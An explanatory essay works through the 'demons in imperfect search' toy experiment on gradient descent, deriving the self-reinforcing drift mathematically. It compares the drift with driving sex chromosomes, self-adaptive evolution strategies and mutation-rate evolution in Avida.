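Exact repetition is even harder to find in a real network. In the toy landscape, an identical ridge returns every 6.28 units, so the loop can build over as many repeats as necessary. If each ridge differed from the last, a push along x₇ at one ridge would often be followed by a push back at the next, and the side coordinate would wander. DaemonicSigil's run doesn't show how much irregularity the loop would survive, but changing the frequencies slightly every few repeats would be a simple way to find out.

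### From 16 side coordinates to 1,000

Real networks have far more than 17 parameters. A reader of the original post asked whether the same thing would happen in 10,000 dimensions, and how the time before capture depends on the number of dimensions. A search in a very high-dimensional space is less likely to get stuck in a local minimum, because the loss must rise in every direction from a minimum, and each extra direction is another possible way out.

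About two and a half years after the original experiment, someone re-ran it with 1,000 side coordinates instead of 16 and 10,000 steps instead of 5,000. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* attributes the re-run to Ulisse Mini. Mini thought the run was heading toward a minimum but wasn't sure whether the other settings needed adjusting for such a large change in size, and said it would be interesting to try other optimizers.

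Pope, by contrast, took the larger version's "very different results" as weak evidence that more dimensions reduce demon formation. He thought this version was a little more like deep learning, though still vastly smaller than any realistic system.

The two readings are compatible. The original ball had stopped by step 4,000, and Mini's was apparently still moving after 10,000 steps. The larger landscape may capture the ball more slowly or less often, and one run cannot show which. It also cannot show how capture time depends on dimension, which is what the reader had asked.

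The comparison also probably doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. Mini described the run as the same experiment apart from the number of dimensions and steps, and was unsure about adjusting anything else, so the step size and ε were probably unchanged. If so, other features of the landscape changed along with the dimension. The calculations below are a check based on DaemonicSigil's formula and were not part of either experiment.

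The first problem is that the wave crests get closer together as the number of coordinates grows. A wave has one frequency for each coordinate, and the average squared frequency is 2. With 17 coordinates, the combined frequency is typically √(2 × 17), or about 5.8. The distance from one crest to the next, measured straight across, is 2π divided by the combined frequency, or about 1.1. With 1,001 coordinates, the combined frequency is about 44.7 and the crests are about 0.14 apart.

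The gradient's part of each step has length 0.2. In the original landscape, a step straight across a wave covers less than a fifth of the distance between crests. In the larger landscape, it covers 1.4 times the distance between crests, so the ball jumps over a ridge without responding to it.

The comparison of 0.2 with 0.14 exaggerates the problem, however, because few steps go straight across any one wave. When thousands of waves contribute about equally to the slope, a step covers only about a twentieth of the spacing of each. The noise isn't a problem either, because it is spread over 1,001 directions and crosses each wave by about 4.5% of the spacing, the same fraction as before.

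The spacing of the waves matters once a few splotches dominate, which is how one would expect a demon to form. Suppose a single splotch dominates and its five waves share the slope equally. Each step then covers about 0.6 of each wave's spacing, which is more than the distance from a trough to the next crest. A ball taking steps this long can't follow the valley between two ridges. The larger run could therefore have failed to produce a demon of one or a few splotches because its steps were too long.

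The second problem would slow the ball even without a demon. In this formula, adding side coordinates also adds hills. The original has 16 splotches with 80 waves in total, and a version with 1,000 side coordinates has 1,000 splotches with 5,000 waves. For a ball at distance r from the x₀ axis, the typical total slope of the hills in the n side directions is

ε·r·√(10n)

In 2,500 steps, noise alone carries the ball about 10 units from the axis in either landscape. At that distance, the formula gives a sideways slope of about 0.3 with 16 side coordinates and 2.5 with 1,000, while the slope along x₀ is about 1 in both. Because the code rescales the whole gradient to length 1, most of each step goes along x₀ in the original, but only about a third does in the larger version.

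| After 2,500 steps, if only noise moves the side coordinates | 16 side coordinates | 1,000 side coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Waves in the landscape | 80 | 5,000 |
| Distance between crests | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| Distance of the ball from the x₀ axis | 10 | 10 |
| Sideways slope of the hills | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Gain in x₀ per step | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The gain in x₀ per step keeps shrinking as the ball drifts further out. If noise alone moved the side coordinates, the gain would fall to about 0.04 by step 10,000, a fifth of its original value. A chart of x₀ would begin to level off, as if the ball were approaching a minimum, even if no pattern had reinforced itself.

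So the two problems distort the result in opposite directions. Long steps make a concentrated demon harder to form, which could produce the weakening that Pope saw. The steeper hills slow progress along x₀ without any self-reinforcing loop, which could produce the approach to a minimum that Mini saw. The side coordinates would be more informative than x₀. A loop probably formed if a few of them moved steadily away from zero while the rest wandered, but if all of them wandered, the steeper hills probably just slowed the ball.

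A fairer comparison would change the settings as well. Reducing ε to about 0.0003 would keep the sideways slope the same at a given distance from the axis. Reducing the step size to about 0.026 would keep the step at the same fraction of the spacing between crests, but the search would then need about 38,000 steps to travel as far as the original could in 5,000. Shorter steps also reduce the total effect of the noise, so it would carry the ball only about 5 units from the axis over the whole run, compared with about 14 in the original. Increasing the noise could compensate, but each step would then contain more noise relative to its gradient part.

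No choice of settings keeps everything else constant as the dimension grows. A convincing test would use several choices, each with many seeds, and measure how often and how quickly the ball was captured. A landscape with 1,000 side coordinates but only 16 splotches would also be useful, because it would add ways out without adding hills.

Counting parameters may be a poor way to compare a toy landscape with a network. In the same post, Pope cites research in which an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters could be trained by adjusting only 40. If training mostly moves in a few dozen directions, 16 side coordinates might be less unrealistic than they seem. The millions of other directions could still matter, since any one of them might offer a way out of a valley.

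### Whether anyone "broke" gradient descent

Pope discussed the experiment in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that people become real experts by breaking things, as they do in computer security. Pope said this works in security because researchers can usually tell whether they have broken a system. In alignment, he said, someone produces a new result or argument and then everyone disagrees about what it means. The demon simulations were one of his two examples of this.

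Pope accepted that DaemonicSigil had found a case in which gradient descent forms a demon, but he called the scenario "extremely unnatural" and not at all like normal deep learning practice. It was therefore unclear whether the case was a valid proof of concept for realistic systems, and the larger run didn't settle the question. According to Pope, nobody clearly demonstrated that gradient descent would produce demons under real-world conditions, much less that such demons would be bad for alignment.

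The objection is fair, and DaemonicSigil had already conceded most of it. The simulation is a proof of concept for the narrower claim that noisy gradient-based search can be captured by a structure nobody designed to capture it. Before February 2020, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted even this, because Wentworth's parable, unlike the simulation, gave no mechanism for the growing walls. The simulation does not show how often anything similar happens in a network, and a larger version could provide only indirect evidence about that.

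The two parts of Pope's last point are separate, since a demon could exist in a real network and be harmless. In the toy landscape the damage is obvious because the loss would otherwise fall forever. Real losses usually have a floor, and a network that stops slightly above it may work perfectly well. Showing harm would require connecting the captured direction to behaviour that people care about.

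Pope suggested that brains may also contain demons. One commenter replied that brains obviously do, as do societies, but expected these demons to be more like a "cognitive cancer" than a part of how values form. The commenter admitted that the word "demon" already implies disapproval.

In the same discussion, the commenter suggested that self-perpetuating stories people tell themselves might count as a harmful example. Someone replied, accepting that self-reinforcing loops can occur in a system that learns while acting, because its actions affect what it experiences next, and so what it learns from. Someone who avoids dogs, for instance, never has the experiences that might make dogs less frightening. The person replying argued that these loops are easier to oversee because they have to work through data that other people can see.

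Brains are weak evidence for the kind of demon in DaemonicSigil's landscape, because a person who avoids dogs changes their own future training data, while the ball only changes its position on a fixed surface. Training a language model on a fixed collection of text is, in this respect, more like the ball. A system that learns from the results of its own actions can have both kinds of feedback loop.

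## Why the toy landscape captures the search, worked out for one wave

The 17-coordinate run shows that capture can happen, but its 80 overlapping waves make it hard to see why. A landscape with one wave and one side coordinate is simple enough to work out by hand. The calculation below starts from DaemonicSigil's published formula but does not appear in the post or its comments.

Call the side coordinate y. The loss is

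L = −x₀ + ε·y·cos θ, where θ = k·x₀ + q·y

The whole numbers k and q are the wave's frequencies along x₀ and y, and k is positive. The ball follows the slope smoothly, with no noise and no rescaling, so each coordinate moves at a speed equal to minus its own slope:

rate of change of x₀ = 1 + ε·k·y·sin θ

rate of change of y = −ε·cos θ + ε·q·y·sin θ

As the ball travels along x₀, θ grows, and the sine and cosine swing between −1 and 1. If θ grew at a steady rate, these swings would cancel and y would go nowhere on average. But θ doesn't grow steadily. Combining the two speeds gives

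rate of change of θ = k + ε·[(k² + q²)·y·sin θ − q·cos θ]

Two small effects therefore survive the averaging. First, the ball spends more time at values of θ where θ changes slowly. Weighting the speed of y by that time, and using the fact that sin² and cos² each average one half, gives a drift of −(ε²q/2k)·[1 + (k² + q²)·y²]. Second, y itself wobbles slightly within each ripple, in step with the sine. That adds another −ε²q/2k. Together:

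average rate of change of y ≈ −(ε²q/2k)·[2 + (k² + q²)·y²]

The approximation holds while the ripples are low enough for the ball to keep crossing them, which means ε·(k² + q²)·|y| well below k.

### Slow uphill, fast downhill

The pull of −x₀ carries the ball forward over one ripple after another. The ball slows down on the uphill side of each crest, where the ripple pushes against this pull, and speeds up on the downhill side, where the ripple adds to it. So the ball spends most of its time on the uphill sides.

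A ripple pushes the ball at right angles to its crest. If the crest lies squarely across the ball's path, the push is straight back. If the crest slants, part of the push is sideways, in one direction on the uphill side and the opposite direction on the downhill side. These sideways pushes are equally strong, but the one on the uphill side lasts longer, so the ball drifts the way it pushes.

With k = 1, q = −1 and ε = 0.1, the crests run diagonally, with x₀ and y increasing together. At y = 3, the ball crosses the steepest part of the downhill side about four times as fast as the steepest part of the uphill side, and it spends about 70% of its time on the uphill side. The uphill side pushes the ball toward larger y, where the ripples are taller and the imbalance is greater.

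The formula contains ε² because one factor of ε comes from the strength of the sideways push and the other from the difference in time. Doubling ε therefore makes the drift four times as fast.

The direction of the drift depends only on the sign of q, not on which side of zero the ball is on. The hills grow in both directions away from y = 0. If the ball starts out drifting toward zero, the ripples shrink at first, but the 2 in the formula carries the ball across, and the ripples then grow again. Either direction of drift therefore ends in taller hills, so a slanted wave always strengthens itself in the long run. In a randomly chosen landscape, only by coincidence would a ridge push the ball in the direction in which the ridge gets taller. Here the formula guarantees it by multiplying each pattern by its own coordinate.

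If the hills grew in one direction only, half of the slanted waves would push the ball toward lower hills and fade. The other half would still run away if the hills kept getting taller for long enough. So the guarantee that every slanted wave runs away is artificial, but waves can run away without it.

### From drift to groove

For k = 1, q = −1 and ε = 0.1, the drift formula becomes

average rate of change of y ≈ 0.01·(1 + y²)

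Starting from y = 0, the solution is y ≈ tan(0.01·t), where t is time. The tangent stays small for a long time and then shoots up. The ball takes about 79 time units to reach y = 1 and about 45 more to reach y = 3. It reaches y = 5 about 135 time units after the start, having crossed about 20 ripples.

At y = 5 the ripples are steep enough that the ball can no longer get over the next crest. It slides along the trough between two crests instead, and since the trough runs diagonally, every unit of progress along x₀ now comes with a unit of movement along y. Progress in x₀ falls from 1 per unit of time to about 1/2. (It recovers slightly, toward 0.55, because the floor of the trough slopes gently down as y increases.)

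Most of this slowdown comes late. In this example, the speeds along x₀ and y add up to about 1 while the ball is still crossing ripples, so its speed along x₀ is about 0.9 when y is 3. That speed takes roughly 124 time units to fall from about 1 to 0.9, then about ten more to fall to 0.5. The original run similarly had a long quiet phase followed by sudden growth. One wave reproduces this pattern even though nothing in the landscape changes when the growth takes off.

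A groove slows the search more the closer it is to lying straight across the path. If we ignore the gentle slope of the floor, the search in the groove keeps q²/(k² + q²) of its original speed along x₀. That fraction is 4/5 for a wave with k = 1 and q = −2, but only 1/5 for one with k = 2 and q = −1.

None of these grooves stops the ball, and the loss keeps falling along the trough forever, just more slowly. A single wave can make the surface curve upward in at most one direction, so stopping the ball requires ridges in other directions too. A pit with walls on all sides therefore needs at least as many waves as there are coordinates. The original landscape has 17 coordinates and 80 waves, which is enough. The complete standstill there must involve many waves at once, which fits the post's description of the demon as a combination of splotches.

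*Demons in Imperfect Search* asks which parameters matter. For one wave, they are the strength of the hills (ε), the slant of the crests (q/k) and how closely packed the ripples are (k² + q²).

### How much weight decay prevents capture

Suppose weight decay of strength λ pulls y toward zero, where the ripples vanish, but leaves x₀ alone. (If it acted on x₀ too, it would halt progress by itself and confuse the comparison.) In the worked example,

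average rate of change of y ≈ 0.01·(1 + y²) − λ·y

Near y = 0 the drift is stronger than the decay, because the decay there is close to zero. The drift is also stronger at large y, because it grows with the square of y while the decay grows only in proportion to y. The decay is strongest relative to the drift at y = 1, where the drift is 0.02. If λ is below about 0.02, the drift is stronger even there, and the runaway still starts by itself, though it develops more slowly than without decay. At λ = 0.01, y takes about 220 time units to reach 5, compared with 135 without decay.

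Above 0.02 there are two points where drift and decay balance:

y = [λ ± √(λ² − 0.0004)] / 0.02

At λ = 0.03, the ball settles at the smaller value, near y = 0.4, and small disturbances die away. But if something pushes it past the larger value, y ≈ 2.6, it runs away as before.

Decay also changes what happens after capture. In the groove, x₀ and y must increase together, but decay pulls y back more strongly as y grows, and this eventually holds back both. The forces balance at roughly y = 1/λ, where x₀ stops completely instead of continuing along the groove without limit.

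The ripple can hold the ball against the full pull of −x₀ only if it is steep enough, which in this example means y must be at least 10. When λ is above about 0.1, 1/λ is less than 10 and there is no trap to stop the ball, however hard the initial push.

| Decay λ on y | What happens without a push | Push needed for capture | Final state after capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | runs away | none | x₀ continues at about half speed |
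| 0.01 | runs away | none | x₀ stops at y ≈ 110 |
| 0.03 | rests at y ≈ 0.4 | past y ≈ 2.6 | x₀ stops at y ≈ 37 |
| 0.05 | rests at y ≈ 0.2 | past y ≈ 4.8 | x₀ stops at y ≈ 22 |
| 0.12 | rests at y ≈ 0.1 | no push is enough | no capture |

The stopping points are up to 10% beyond 1/λ because the floor of the trough also slopes down along y.

A little weight decay makes the result worse for the search. Without it, the ball keeps half its speed, but at λ = 0.01 the ball stops. Strong decay prevents capture entirely, but it also holds y near zero, whether or not a large y would be useful. A large y has no use in the toy, but in a network, parameters often have to be large for the network to work, and strong decay shrinks those too.

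For this wave, the runaway starts by itself below λ = 2ε², and the trap disappears above about λ = ε. Both limits fall as the hills get smaller, but the lower one falls faster. At ε = 0.1, the upper limit is 5 times the lower one. At the original ε of 0.0025, the limits are 0.0000125 and 0.0025, a ratio of 200.

### From one wave back to eighty

The original ε is 40 times smaller than the one in the worked example, so the drift is 1,600 times slower. At that rate, the same wave alone would need about 250,000 time units to capture the ball, but the entire original run covers at most 1,000 (5,000 steps of 0.2). The one-wave calculation explains the direction and shape of the runaway but, taken literally, greatly overestimates how long it takes.

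Noise accounts for part of the difference. In the first 2,500 steps, it typically moves each side coordinate about 2.4 units from zero, which skips the slowest part of the growth. From there, the wave needs about 63,000 time units. The extra coordinates account for another part. With them, k² + q² in the formula becomes the sum of the squares of all 17 frequencies, which averages 34, compared with 2 in the worked example. This reduces the time to about 4,000 units. The original waves are also stronger because each combines a sine and a cosine, which roughly halves that time.

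That leaves about 2,000 time units for a typical wave, which is still twice the length of the run, and the capture happened well before the run ended. Some of the 80 waves are much stronger or better slanted than average, and several can push the same way. These differences and combined pushes could explain the rest of the gap, but the calculation doesn't show that they do.

The one-wave case also leaves out interactions between waves. Each splotch depends on all 17 coordinates, so when the ball moves along x₇, it crosses the ridges of the other splotches at a new angle and speed. A splotch that was pushing the ball one way may start to push it in a different direction.

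One wave in five has a frequency of zero along x₀. The drift formula divides by k, so it doesn't apply to these waves. Their ridges run parallel to the x₀ axis, so the ball doesn't cross them as it moves forward, and their push doesn't average out. This push is proportional to ε rather than ε², which makes it much stronger at first. Such a wave might quickly carry a side coordinate away from zero, or hold it in a side valley and block the drift caused by other waves. It can't directly oppose progress along x₀, because it has no slope in that direction.

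Rescaling the gradient to a fixed step length changes how fast the ball moves along its path, but if the steps are small and there is no noise, the path stays the same and the ball ends up in the same groove. With fixed-length steps, progress along x₀ per step falls to about 71% of its original value, instead of half, because the ball takes full-length steps along the diagonal. Steps of 0.2 are too large for the paths to match exactly where the ripples are close together.

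### The reproduction with one side coordinate

A commenter on *Tessellating Hills* also reduced the problem to a single side coordinate in an experiment, keeping the seed and other settings but raising ε to 0.10. The ball was captured as before. With only two coordinates in total, the loss could be plotted as a surface with the ball's path across it.

The drift formula suggests why the larger ε was useful. Without noise, a single unit-strength wave with k = 1 and q = −1 would take more than a million steps to capture the ball at ε = 0.0025, but fewer than 700 at ε = 0.10. Noise would typically move y by about 3.7 in that shorter time, so it matters about as much as the drift in this small version.

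DaemonicSigil first worried that the model didn't depend on secondary selection after all, because with one side coordinate there is only one splotch and it has no others to beat. DaemonicSigil then tried a few more seeds. Some, such as 1725, produced no demon-like behaviour, which DaemonicSigil took as a sign that selection still had some effect.

The commenter disagreed, saying that the ridges in seed 1725 were exactly orthogonal to x₀, meaning that they lay squarely across the path. This is a special case that probably becomes exponentially less likely as the number of dimensions grows. In a longer run with that seed, progress also dropped sharply after about 15,000 steps. The commenter proposed instead that the search gets stuck on the first ridge that isn't orthogonal to its path, without any serious selection.

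The one-wave formula mostly supports the commenter. The drift is zero when the ridges lie squarely across the path (q = 0), but for any other wave that varies along x₀, it is never zero and never reverses. Since each frequency takes one of five values, 64% of waves vary along both x₀ and their own side coordinate. Each of these would run away if it were alone, so no competition between ridges is needed to find a rare one with the right slant.

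The late slowdown in seed 1725 also fits this explanation. Noise moves y by about 0.14 per step, which typically adds up to about 17 over 15,000 steps. With ε = 0.10, a single wave of strength 1 with k = 1 and q = 0 can stop the ball once y reaches 10. So noise could eventually carry the ball to where the ripples block it, even without drift.

The splotch has five waves, though, and the chance that all five have q = 0 is only 1 in 3,125, so finding such a seed after a few tries would be quite a coincidence. Some of the waves may have slanted but been too weak to matter, or the description may have been slightly imprecise. Printing the five pairs of frequencies for that seed would show whether all five have q = 0.

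Either way, a seed without a demon is poor evidence of selection, because demons could appear with some seeds and not others even if they don't compete.

Waves within one splotch can still compete in a sense, because waves with opposite slants push the same coordinate in opposite directions. For example, we can add a second wave, with k = 2, q = 2 and half the squared strength, to the worked wave, which has k = 1 and q = −1. Their combined drift is proportional to 1 − 2y². Near y = 0 the first wave pushes harder, so y increases. The second wave's ripples are closer together and gain more from the extra height, so the two pushes balance at y ≈ 0.7 and y comes to rest there. If noise takes the ball below y ≈ −0.7, the second wave pushes harder and the ball runs away in the negative direction.

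So the winner depends on where the ball is. This is competition in the ordinary sense, but the sum of two pushes at each point decides it. Wentworth described a long series of encounters in which better steerers gradually replace worse ones, and that does not happen here.

### Whether a better ridge can overtake an earlier one

With 16 splotches, several loops could run away at once. One reader of *Tessellating Hills* summed up the mechanism by saying that the pattern that pushes hardest will beat weaker ones, even if they all have feedback loops, and DaemonicSigil agreed. Whether this is right depends on how the loops grow.

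Suppose there are two rivals. A starts at size 2 with a growth rate of 1. B is the better design, with a growth rate of 1.5, but it starts at size 1.

Under exponential growth, A and B each grow in proportion to their size. A follows 2·eᵗ and B follows e^(1.5t), so B overtakes A at t = 2·ln 2, or about 1.4. After that, B's share keeps rising toward 100%. A larger head start for A would only delay the crossing.

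If growth is proportional to the square of size, the outcome is different. The solution is

size at time t = 1 / (1/starting size − rate × t)

which becomes infinite in a finite time. A escapes to infinity at t = 0.5. B would have done so at t ≈ 0.67, but when A escapes, B has only reached 4. An early lead has beaten a better design. The winner is the rival with the larger product of rate and starting size, which is 2 for A and 1.5 for B.

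Growth can also be slower than exponential. If each grows at a rate proportional to the square root of its size, B overtakes A at t ≈ 1.7, but A never disappears. Both keep growing, and B's size approaches 2.25 times A's.

Origin-of-life researchers have long compared these cases because early self-copying molecules might have followed any of them. In *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, Karev and Koonin (2013) credit Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith with a general law in which growth is proportional to size raised to some power. A power of 1 gives survival of the fittest, a power above 1 gives "survival of the common", and a power below 1 gives survival of everybody.

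The best-known model with squared growth is the *hypercycle*, which Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster developed in the 1970s. It is a ring of self-copying molecules, each of which helps the next copy itself, with the last helping the first. When several rings start at similar concentrations, the fastest-growing one tends to win (Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, *Hypercycle*, 2016). Once one ring dominates, another can hardly replace it, even with a much higher growth rate. Eigen and Schuster used this "once-for-ever" selection to explain why life has a single genetic code.

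The model is better established as mathematics than as chemistry. Nobody had demonstrated a hypercycle in the laboratory when Szostak and colleagues wrote. According to Karev and Koonin, almost all artificial replicators studied in experiments grow more slowly than exponentially, mainly because finished copies interfere with further copying. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1997), in *From Replicators to Reproducers*, argued that the first replicators would also have grown this way, leaving a varied population instead of a single dominant replicator.

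Mariano and Fontanari (2024), in *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators*, model two types that share a population of fixed size. Under exponential growth in a very large population, the type with the higher rate wins from any starting mix. Under squared growth, a type wins only if its starting share is above a threshold. With the rates of A and B above, the threshold for A is 60%, and A wins because it starts with two thirds. A newcomer with a rate 100 times the resident's still needs about 1% of the population before it can spread, so a single mutant in a large population will almost certainly fail. In their simulations of finite populations, either type can win by chance near a threshold.

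The drift in the toy landscape is close to the squared law. For a typical wave in the original landscape, the y² term exceeds the constant 2 once y passes about 0.25, and noise takes most side coordinates well beyond that during the first phase. A coordinate at 4 then has the same advantage over one at 1 as it would get from a growth rate four times as high. The reader's summary holds when the patterns start equal, but noise makes them unequal, so which splotches take off first depends partly on how well they steer and partly on luck.

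The comparison with molecules fails in one respect. In a population of fixed size, one type of molecule can become more common only if the other becomes rarer, but one splotch can grow without another shrinking. A ball that enters a groove made by one splotch keeps moving and still crosses the ridges of others, so those splotches can also keep growing. The ball can stop completely only if many waves together hold it in place. The splotches in the final demon could therefore be there because they jointly trap the ball, at least as much as because they outcompeted others.

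The original charts don't show whether splotches take over because of their slants and strengths or by luck, because a single seed fixes both the landscape and the noise. Running the same landscape many times with different noise would help distinguish the two. If the same few splotches took over every time, their slants and strengths would be determining the outcome, and there would be a case for calling it selection. If different ones took over each time, the outcome would just depend on which splotch the search reached first.

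## Simulated evolution in which programs and genes protect themselves

Genes and evolving programs make copies of themselves, and the copies compete, so selection clearly acts on them. It is harder to tell whether the splotches in a toy landscape compete, partly because nothing there copies itself. Some genes and programs also influence what the search tries next, by affecting which chromosome enters the next generation, how large the next mutation is, or whether a cut in a program hits important code.

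### A Y chromosome that leaves only sons

*Demons in Imperfect Search* gives the example of a gene that makes its bearer's offspring more likely to be male, so that the population becomes more and more male until the species dies out. One reader doubted this, arguing that selection against the gene should grow as the surplus of males grows.

Selection on most genes does push a male-biased sex ratio back toward 1:1. Every child has one father and one mother, so when males outnumber females three to one, the average male has a third as many offspring as the average female. A parent who produces only sons then has a third as many grandchildren as one who produces the same number of daughters. Sons and daughters both inherit and pass on genes on ordinary chromosomes, so a male-biasing gene on one of these chromosomes becomes rarer. The statistician R. A. Fisher was the first to explain even sex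 ratios this way.

A follow-up comment added the missing condition that the gene must be on the Y chromosome. In humans and many other animals, males have an X and a Y chromosome and females have two Xs, so a father passes his Y only to his sons. His daughters' children therefore don't affect how far the gene spreads.

In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, Hamilton (1967) worked out how a mutant Y chromosome would spread if its sperm always won the race to fertilize. A male who carries it has only sons. If mating is random, he has as many offspring as a normal male but twice as many sons, all of whom carry the mutant. The ratio of mutant to normal males therefore doubles each generation. If one male in 1,000 starts with the mutant, the ratio rises from 1:999 to 1,024:999 in ten generations.

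Hamilton assumed that each female has two offspring, which would keep a normal population at a constant size. Only normal males father daughters, so the number of females in each generation equals the number in the previous one multiplied by the share of males who were normal. Starting with 1,000 of each sex, this gives:

| Generation | Males with the driving Y | Females |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
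| 5 | 3% | 970 |
| 10 | 51% | 412 |
| 12 | 80% | 67 |
| 14 | 94% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 97% | 0.08 |

This matches Hamilton's result, in which the expected number of females falls below one in the 15th generation. A census would find almost nothing unusual in the first five generations.

The self-reinforcing loop here is the mutation's exponential spread. The shortage of females doesn't slow it, because the shortage reduces the offspring of mutant and normal males equally. Idealized gradient descent cannot increase its own loss, but natural selection can harm a species, and here it wipes out the whole population.

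A driving X chromosome, which makes males father only daughters, spreads about a third as fast as a driving Y, because an X spends only a third of its generations in males, where the drive acts. The population grows at first because there are more mothers, then collapses when there are too few males to fertilize them.

Hamilton also described how a mutation on another chromosome can counter a driving Y by inactivating the relevant part of it. By Fisher's argument, this mutation spreads because its bearers produce the scarce sex. Hamilton calculated that it would slow the driving Y but never stop it, and would also hide the Y's effect. He suggested that a history of such episodes might help explain why Y chromosomes are so often inert.

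The other check is local mating. If animals mate only with their neighbours, a driving Y wipes out the population around it, and normal immigrants move into the empty space. Separate patches thus protect a species roughly as restarts protect a computer search, but only if the driver doesn't reach every patch first.

Hamilton noted that driving X chromosomes are not uncommon in some wild fruit flies, and *Sex chromosome meiotic drive* (2001) reports that many species with them have evolved suppressors. More generally, meiotic drive occurs when a gene gets into more than half of the eggs or sperm. Presgraves (2026) says it is more common and widespread than biologists used to think.

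The extreme case in the table is much rarer. Hamilton knew of only one comparable driving Y, in the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, where other genes seemed to restrain it. He thought such cases should be rare, since a species prone to these mutations would not last long. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to check by counting living examples.

### Step sizes that shrink after every failure

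An *evolution strategy* is a computer search that makes random changes to a list of numbers and keeps the result if it scores better. Large changes help the search explore and small ones help it home in on a low point, so many evolution strategies adjust the size of the changes, or step size, as they run. Ingo Rechenberg introduced a rule that increases the step size if more than one in five recent changes succeeded and decreases it if fewer did. Hans-Paul Schwefel later gave each candidate its own step size, which its offspring inherit with some random variation, so that competition among candidates adjusts the step sizes.

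Rudolph (2001), in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, proved that this kind of adjustment can trap a search forever. In his test problem, the search is in a region where no small change helps, and worse solutions separate it from a better region. A mutation succeeds only if it jumps straight into the better region. Every other mutation fails, and each failure shrinks the steps, which makes the next jump less likely to succeed.

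Suppose the first mutation has a 1% chance of landing in the better region, and each failure reduces the chance by a tenth. The successive chances are 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, which add up to 10%. The search therefore has less than a 10% chance of reaching that region, even if it runs forever. If the mutation steps had stayed the same size, it would have had a 99% chance of getting there within 500 tries.

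Rudolph showed that the chances have a finite sum whether mutations are drawn from a normal distribution or from a Cauchy distribution, which produces many more long jumps. Long jumps don't help if they keep getting shorter at this rate.

If the steps shrink slowly enough, the search is certain to escape eventually, but this can take extremely long. Suppose the chance of success is 1% on the first try, half of that on the second, a third of that on the third and so on. These chances add up to infinity, so escape is certain, but the search needs about 10³⁰ tries for an even chance. Rudolph also pointed out that shrinking the steps this slowly makes the search very slow to home in on any low point. He thought it might be better to keep the usual rule and add one extra offspring per generation whose mutation never shrinks, but he did not know whether this would help in practice.

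The proof covers searches that never accept a worse candidate and that mutate each number independently. Rudolph saw no obvious reason why other versions should behave differently, but he left the question open. In *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy to a Critical Point*, Glasmachers later proved a convergence result for a search of this type. The two results are compatible because "global" there means that the search converges from any starting point, and the critical point it reaches need not be the best one.

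Inherited step sizes can also fail for a reason unrelated to selection. In *Bias in Standard Self-Adaptive Evolution Strategies*, Omeradzic and Beyer (2024) studied the Rastrigin function, a bowl covered with regular pits. The standard way of varying the step size is biased, and when the pits are pronounced, this bias holds the step size steady and prevents convergence. They proposed drawing the variations from a normal distribution instead.

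The trap in Rudolph's proof is a self-reinforcing loop that needs only one candidate, because failure shrinks the steps and smaller steps cause more failure. Testing whether competition produces the same result requires a population in which different mutation rates can displace one another.

### Mutation rates in Avida

Avida is a virtual world in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) used it to test whether evolution would settle on a good mutation rate. Each population had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions. The first programs could only copy themselves. A program's running speed doubled with each rewarded logic function it evolved to perform, so it reproduced faster.

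The researchers first tried 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per program per generation, and ran each 50 times for about 15,000 generations. The best rate was 4.641. They then let each program inherit its own rate, with small random changes, and started the populations at rates well above or well below the best one.

| Mutation rate | Final fitness relative to the ancestor (log₁₀) | Equivalent number of doublings |
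|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.641 | 14.45 | 48 |
| Evolving, starting at 10 | 4.61 | 15 |
| Evolving, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 | 4 |

Both sets of evolving populations ended with rates far below the best value. In the populations that started at 10, the rate fell to the best value and then continued below it. The populations that started low increased their rates for a while but stayed more than a hundredfold below the best value.

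This happens because mutation is harmful in the short term. At 4.641 mutations per program, fewer than one offspring in 100 is an exact copy of its parent, and most mutations that have any effect are harmful. A program that mutates less immediately has more healthy offspring. When Clune and colleagues competed programs with the best rate against otherwise identical programs that never mutated, the non-mutating ones drove the others extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs. The high rate helped only later. Among populations with fixed rates, the lowest rate gave the highest fitness before generation 50, and 4.641 overtook the others only around generation 230.

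Clune and colleagues suspected that the shape of the landscape was responsible, so they built a simpler one whose shape they could control. A program's fitness depended only on how many of its ten positions held a particular instruction, and the favoured number switched every 300 generations. Mutation rates evolved to near the best value when there was no valley between the low and high peaks, or only a narrow one. Wider valleys raised the best rate but lowered the rate that evolved, which ended up orders of magnitude too low.

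Clune and colleagues call the process self-reinforcing. A lower mutation rate makes a program less likely to appear on the far side of the valley, which gives programs with even lower rates more time to take over. The effect is large when crossing takes several mutations at once. If it takes four, halving the rate makes a crossing about 16 times less likely.

Direct contests between two lineages support this account. The lineages started in equal numbers on the lower peak, one with the best rate for that landscape, 0.24, and the other with a rate of 0.06. Within 300 generations, the first had taken over in 149 of 250 contests and the second in 24, with the rest undecided. When one member of the first lineage started across the valley, which removed the wait for a crossing, the second lineage never took over. So the low rate usually loses, but it has some chance of winning during the wait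 for a crossing, and each change of environment starts another wait.

This is closer to secondary selection than anything in the one-wave landscape. Different mutation rates compete, the winners change what the search samples, and that change favours still lower rates. The researchers also varied how often the mutation rate itself could mutate, over four orders of magnitude, and the mutation rate settled at the same level each time. If the result depended on which variant appeared first, it would probably have varied more between runs.

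The loop in this kind of search can run in either direction, though, depending on the landscape. *Mutation Rate Evolution* argues for "an inescapable evolutionary bias toward increasing mutation rates", because a lineage that mutates more often benefits immediately when it gets a good mutation, while the benefit of mutating less builds up slowly. Clune and colleagues reply that a related prediction of runaway increase seems to assume a smooth landscape, and that the increase should not happen on rugged ones.

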